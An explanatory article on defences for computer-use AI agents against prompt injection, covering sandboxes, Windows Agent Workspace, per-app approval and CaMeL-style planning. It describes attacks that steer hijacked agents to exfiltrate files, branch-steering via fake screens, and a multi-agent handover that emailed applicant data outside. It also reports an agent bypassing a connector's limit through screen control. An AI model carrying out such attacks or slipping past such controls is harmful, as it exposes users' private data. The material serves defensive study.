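A virtual machine is the strictest of the common limits. It has its own disk, and the user or developer copies in only the files the task needs. If the task needs only invoices, a hijacked agent can't email the user's contracts, because they were never copied in. The user can delete the machine afterwards, along with anything the attacker installed on it. Anthropic lets developers who use its computer use tool decide whether to run it in a virtual machine, since they supply the environment the agent controls.

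Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* tells users of this consumer product that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". OpenAI similarly warns that screen control in Codex can change apps and system settings outside the user's current project.

Convenience probably explains much of this. Someone filing invoices in a virtual machine would have to install the accounting program there, copy files in and out, and sign in to their mail again. Signing in also exposes the mailbox to a hijacked agent, as it does when the agent runs on a company's servers.

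A clean browser profile is a simpler form of separation. The browser built into Claude Code's desktop app has none of the user's saved logins or history, according to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, so an attacker who hijacks an agent there isn't already logged in to the user's email. For tasks where the agent needs to act as the user, Anthropic recommends its Chrome extension, which shares the user's logins. These are often the tasks where a hijack would do the most harm.

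### Agent Workspace on Windows 11

Operating systems have long kept people who share a computer out of each other's files. Microsoft's Agent Workspace applies this separation to agents by giving each one its own Windows account. The agent also gets its own desktop in a separate session, so it can use some apps while the user works in others. Microsoft considers this setup more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine.

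Microsoft described the design on 16 October 2025 and in November began gradually releasing it to Windows Insiders, who test early versions. Copilot Actions, Microsoft's experimental desktop agent, runs in the workspace. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) points out that a separate account distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's. Investigators could tell whether the agent or the user had opened a folder, but not which document had led the agent to open it.

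In the October design, an agent could access folders such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures during the preview. An agent hijacked while sorting photographs could therefore have read a contract in Documents. To keep agents out of these folders, the user had to turn the whole feature off.

Microsoft changed this in preview builds from 26100.7344 onwards, according to an update to its support page dated 5 December 2025. Windows now asks for consent by default before an agent can use the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. For each agent, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it.

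Microsoft's update on how Windows 11's AI agents get access to files looks more like a change than a clarification. Its October text described the access without mentioning a consent prompt, and the support page ties the new controls to newer builds. TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* instead treated the update as a clarification that turning on the feature had not given agents access to files.

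The control is still coarse, because one choice covers all six folders. A user who lets an agent collect invoices from Downloads also gives it access to Documents. By default, the agent can also use every app installed for all users of the computer. The owner can limit this by installing apps only for particular accounts, but few people are likely to reorganise their software for an agent.

Microsoft also offers the stricter arrangement. Its Windows 365 for Agents runs agents in cloud virtual machines instead of on the user's device, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft remakes Windows for an era of autonomous AI agents*.

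### Restricting the network

An attacker who wants to steal a contract has to get it off the computer. A network restriction is meant to prevent this by letting the agent connect only to approved addresses. For an agent editing photographs in an offline app, the user could block every connection except the one to the model without interfering with the task.

In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a narrow version of this for shell commands in Claude Code's auto mode. When sandboxing is on, each command comes with a list of the addresses it needs. The system reviews the list with the command, opens those addresses for that command alone and refuses others. This is practical because a shell command is a separate program that starts and ends. A mail app may keep its connection open all day, so a click in it has no such boundary.

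Email is also the hardest channel to control with network restrictions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the rules permit SMTP, the protocol for sending email, an injected prompt can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The computer connects to the same mail server regardless of who receives the message, so blocking connections to an attacker's own servers doesn't prevent this.

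Strict rules also make the agent much worse at research, because the user can't list in advance every site that might hold the answer. In most permission modes, the browser in Claude Code's desktop app prompts the user about each new site, so comparing twenty suppliers could mean twenty prompts. It also treats subdomains as separate sites.

### Approving one app at a time

With per-app approval, the user decides which programs the agent may operate. Claude asks the first time it needs an app, and the approval lasts for the session, or for 30 minutes in Claude Code sessions started from a phone through Dispatch. Anthropic also sets a level of control for each kind of app, which the user can't change:

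| Kind of app | What Claude may do there |
|---|---|
| Web browsers and trading platforms | Look at the window, but not operate it |
| Terminals and code editors | Scroll and click, but not use the keyboard |
| All other apps | Use both mouse and keyboard freely |

These levels prevent some of the worst outcomes. A hijacked agent can't type a command into a terminal, even if the user has approved the terminal. For web pages, Claude has to use its browser tools, which have their own checks. Anthropic's Cowork guide lists trading platforms as blocked by default.

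Mail apps, however, are in the last group, so Claude has full control of them. The invoice task needs the mail app, and approving it lets the agent read and send email. Mail apps can also attach files, so per-app approval might not stop a hijacked agent from sending out the contract. Per-app approval would still protect private data in apps the task doesn't need, such as a messaging app the user hasn't approved.

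The harness also reduces what the agent is exposed to. Claude Code hides other apps while Claude works and leaves the terminal window that runs the session out of the screenshots Claude receives. The user can press Escape at any time to stop the agent. The harness intercepts that key press, so an injected instruction can't use it to dismiss a dialog.

Enforcing these approvals on a graphical desktop is difficult because clicks and keystrokes don't specify an app. The harness has to determine which app's window is under each click and which app has the keyboard focus at each keystroke. Both can change after a single click. If the agent clicks a link in an email, the browser may come to the front and receive whatever the agent types next.

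The harness therefore has to check before every action, including each one in a batch. Even then, another window can take focus between the check and the keystroke, much as the drifting pop-up moved between the screenshot and the click.

Some apps can also open others that the user never approved. In Anthropic's example, a link in an email opens in Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't stop the link from opening. Users can also block apps, but Anthropic warns that actions in allowed apps may still affect blocked ones. In August 2026, Anthropic extended Claude Code's approval check to parts of the Mac desktop that it hadn't covered.

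The operating system is better placed to enforce such rules because it routes each click and keystroke to its destination. Apple plans to take this approach with per-app choices in macOS 27.3, though a permitted app could still open a link or file in another app.

Per-app approval interrupts the user and requires them to guess which apps a task will need. If they approve everything to avoid the prompts, they lose most of the protection.

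### Keeping passwords and payments for the user

The user can also take over the mouse and keyboard at sensitive moments. If they type a password while the harness takes no screenshots, the model never receives it, so a hijacked agent can't pass it on or use it to log in elsewhere.

The protection is weaker once the user hands back control, because the agent is then in a logged-in session and can usually do whatever the site allows without asking for the password again. Having the user complete the final payment step protects them better, because they can check the amount and recipient before any money moves. This check doesn't help if the recipient's account number came from a convincing fake invoice.

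Claude Code's built-in browser requires the user's input before Claude buys something or creates an account, even on an approved site. Similarly, one of Microsoft's principles for Windows is that agents should get card details only for specific purposes the user has authorised.

A rule is a limit outside the model only if ordinary software enforces it. Anthropic trains and instructs Claude to avoid trading stocks and entering sensitive data on the desktop, but it tells users to block access to sensitive apps rather than rely on this. It advises them to keep computer use away from banking, healthcare and government apps.

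When an agent hands over control, someone has to be present to take it. A person who assigns a booking from their phone and returns to find the agent waiting at the payment page has probably saved some time, but less than they expected.

### Writing the plan before reading the invoice

Besides limiting what an agent can reach, another approach prevents outside text from choosing the agent's next step. Its best-known form is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to give planning and reading to two different models.

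Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the parts of the system. Suppose the user asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice and email the total to their accountant:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but no outside content. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and emails it to the accountant.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
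3. When a step requires reading the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an amount.
4. The interpreter stores the value without showing it to the planning model. It attaches a tag, called a capability, that records where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies security policies to the tags and allows or refuses the call.

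Instructions in the invoice to send a contract may fool the quarantined model, but it can't open a folder or send an email. At worst, it returns the wrong total. The program contains no step for finding contracts, and text in the invoice can't add one. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity. It holds however persuasive the text is, as long as the user's request is trustworthy and the interpreter works correctly.

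Control-flow integrity doesn't guarantee that the values the program uses are right. If the program sends a file to an address found in a document, an attacker could change the address without changing the program. The policies deal with this, and one might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, the benchmark for agents that call tools. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL can't handle tasks where outside text has to determine the steps, such as "do what my colleague asks in this email".

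Policies can also block the user's own work. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs, using rules about every path the program could take. One of their rules covers payments:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step on every path", and "tainted" means a value comes from an untrusted source. The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from untrusted text. It would block payment of the false invoice, but also of every genuine one, because those amounts come from outsiders' documents too. To pay invoices at all, the user would have to relax the rule, perhaps by taking account numbers from their own list of suppliers and confirming each amount.

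### Planning without seeing the screen

CaMeL's planner can write a short program because its tools have clear purposes. On a desktop, the planner has to plan without ever seeing the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the design by having the planner write a branch for each expected situation.

At each stage, the interpreter asks a quarantined vision model to describe the screen. A quarantined model then checks the description against a condition the planner wrote earlier, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and returns only true or false. The interpreter follows the matching branch and clicks at coordinates the vision model supplies. The planner receives none of these results.

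The plans become much longer than those for tool-based tasks:

| Average per plan | Tool-based tasks (AgentDojo) | Desktop tasks (OSWorld) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of each desktop plan consists of fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt.

The paper reports that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed as an ordinary agent with a limit of 15 steps. With isolation, it completed 62 of them when it could try five plans and any success counted, and 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The first attempt matters more on a real desktop, because a failed plan may have sent an email or changed a file before the next one starts.

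With a small open model, the isolated version completed 15.0% of 339 tasks on its first attempt, while the ordinary agent completed about 17.7%. The isolated version also had a much stronger model to write its plans. The paper reports a 19% improvement for the small model, but this seems to compare the isolated version's best of three attempts with a single ordinary run.

These experiments used models from 2025. The planner's ability affected the results more than the choice of vision model did, so current models would probably lose fewer tasks, but no figures for them have been published. Better planning won't help when information the plan needs doesn't exist yet. In the OSWorld 2.0 task where a chat message changes the purchasing rules halfway through, a plan written at the start would need a branch for a rule that nobody had announced.

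The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, a moderate increase. A variant that calls the planner again at every step, still without showing it the screen, used 29.6 times as many.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

The main remaining attack is branch steering, in which a misleading screen sends the agent down a harmful branch of its own plan. One defence compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and a second used an independent vision model to check the result. Fake cookie notices in advertisements got past the first in some cases, and altered pixels got past both. Stricter checks caught more attacks but blocked more legitimate work. The vision model also raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

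The researchers argue that branch steering is still much less dangerous than ordinary injection, because the attacker can use only actions already in the plan. This is a real restriction when the actions are specific, such as "send email" or "read calendar". It is much weaker when the action is "click", because a click's effect depends on what is under the pointer, and the vision model chooses the pointer's position from a screen the attacker can manipulate. An agent that planned to close a cookie notice could click something else instead.

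CaMeL's policies would normally catch some of these errors, but they don't transfer well to the desktop. A policy can check whether an email may go to a certain address, but to check whether a click at (600, 300) is safe, it needs something that reliably translates the position into an action, such as "confirm payment".

The guarantee can also fail when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. They asked it to summarise job applicants' information and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. Hostile text in the applicant database didn't change the plans of the first two agents. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed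 the data to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it individually and 0.0% with the fix. Despite the 0.2% rate, their own attack shows that someone who targets the handover between agents can get through. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

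### Replacing clicks with structured requests

Many of these difficulties arise because the agent acts by clicking, so one option is to have it use actions defined by developers instead, where possible. Apple's App Intents framework lets developers declare actions that their apps offer to Siri and other parts of the system. The Model Context Protocol similarly lets services and local programs offer actions to a model. As with a calendar's API, the developer could offer "create event" and leave out "delete event".

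An agent limited to that action can't delete events, even if an attacker hijacks it. The request also has a clear meaning, so software can check it against a security policy and a confirmation prompt can describe it accurately. This limit may not slow the user down either. Anthropic says that fetching messages through its Slack connector takes seconds, while working through Slack on the screen takes much longer and leads to more mistakes.

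Structured tools can also run inside a separate account. By default, Windows keeps "agent connectors", which use the Model Context Protocol, inside Agent Workspace and asks the user before letting agents run them.

Structured interfaces still carry text written by strangers. A calendar invitation can contain hostile instructions in its description, and the model reads them whether they arrive in a named field or a screenshot. The attack by Peters-Gill and colleagues started with a database query and needed no screen. A structured interface limits what a hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't prevent the hijack. A tool that can send any message to any address still gives an attacker many options.

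The larger drawback of removing screen control is that agents could no longer do the tasks for which people most need it. They control the screen largely because so much software has no such interface.

Another problem is that an agent with screen control as a fallback can bypass a connector's limits. If a user gives an agent read-only access to their calendar through a connector but also lets it operate the calendar app, the agent can still delete events by clicking. In the Reuters test, Muse reached Signal through the screen, without using Meta's Connector. The connector's limit holds only if the user also keeps the agent out of the app and any browser logged in to the calendar.
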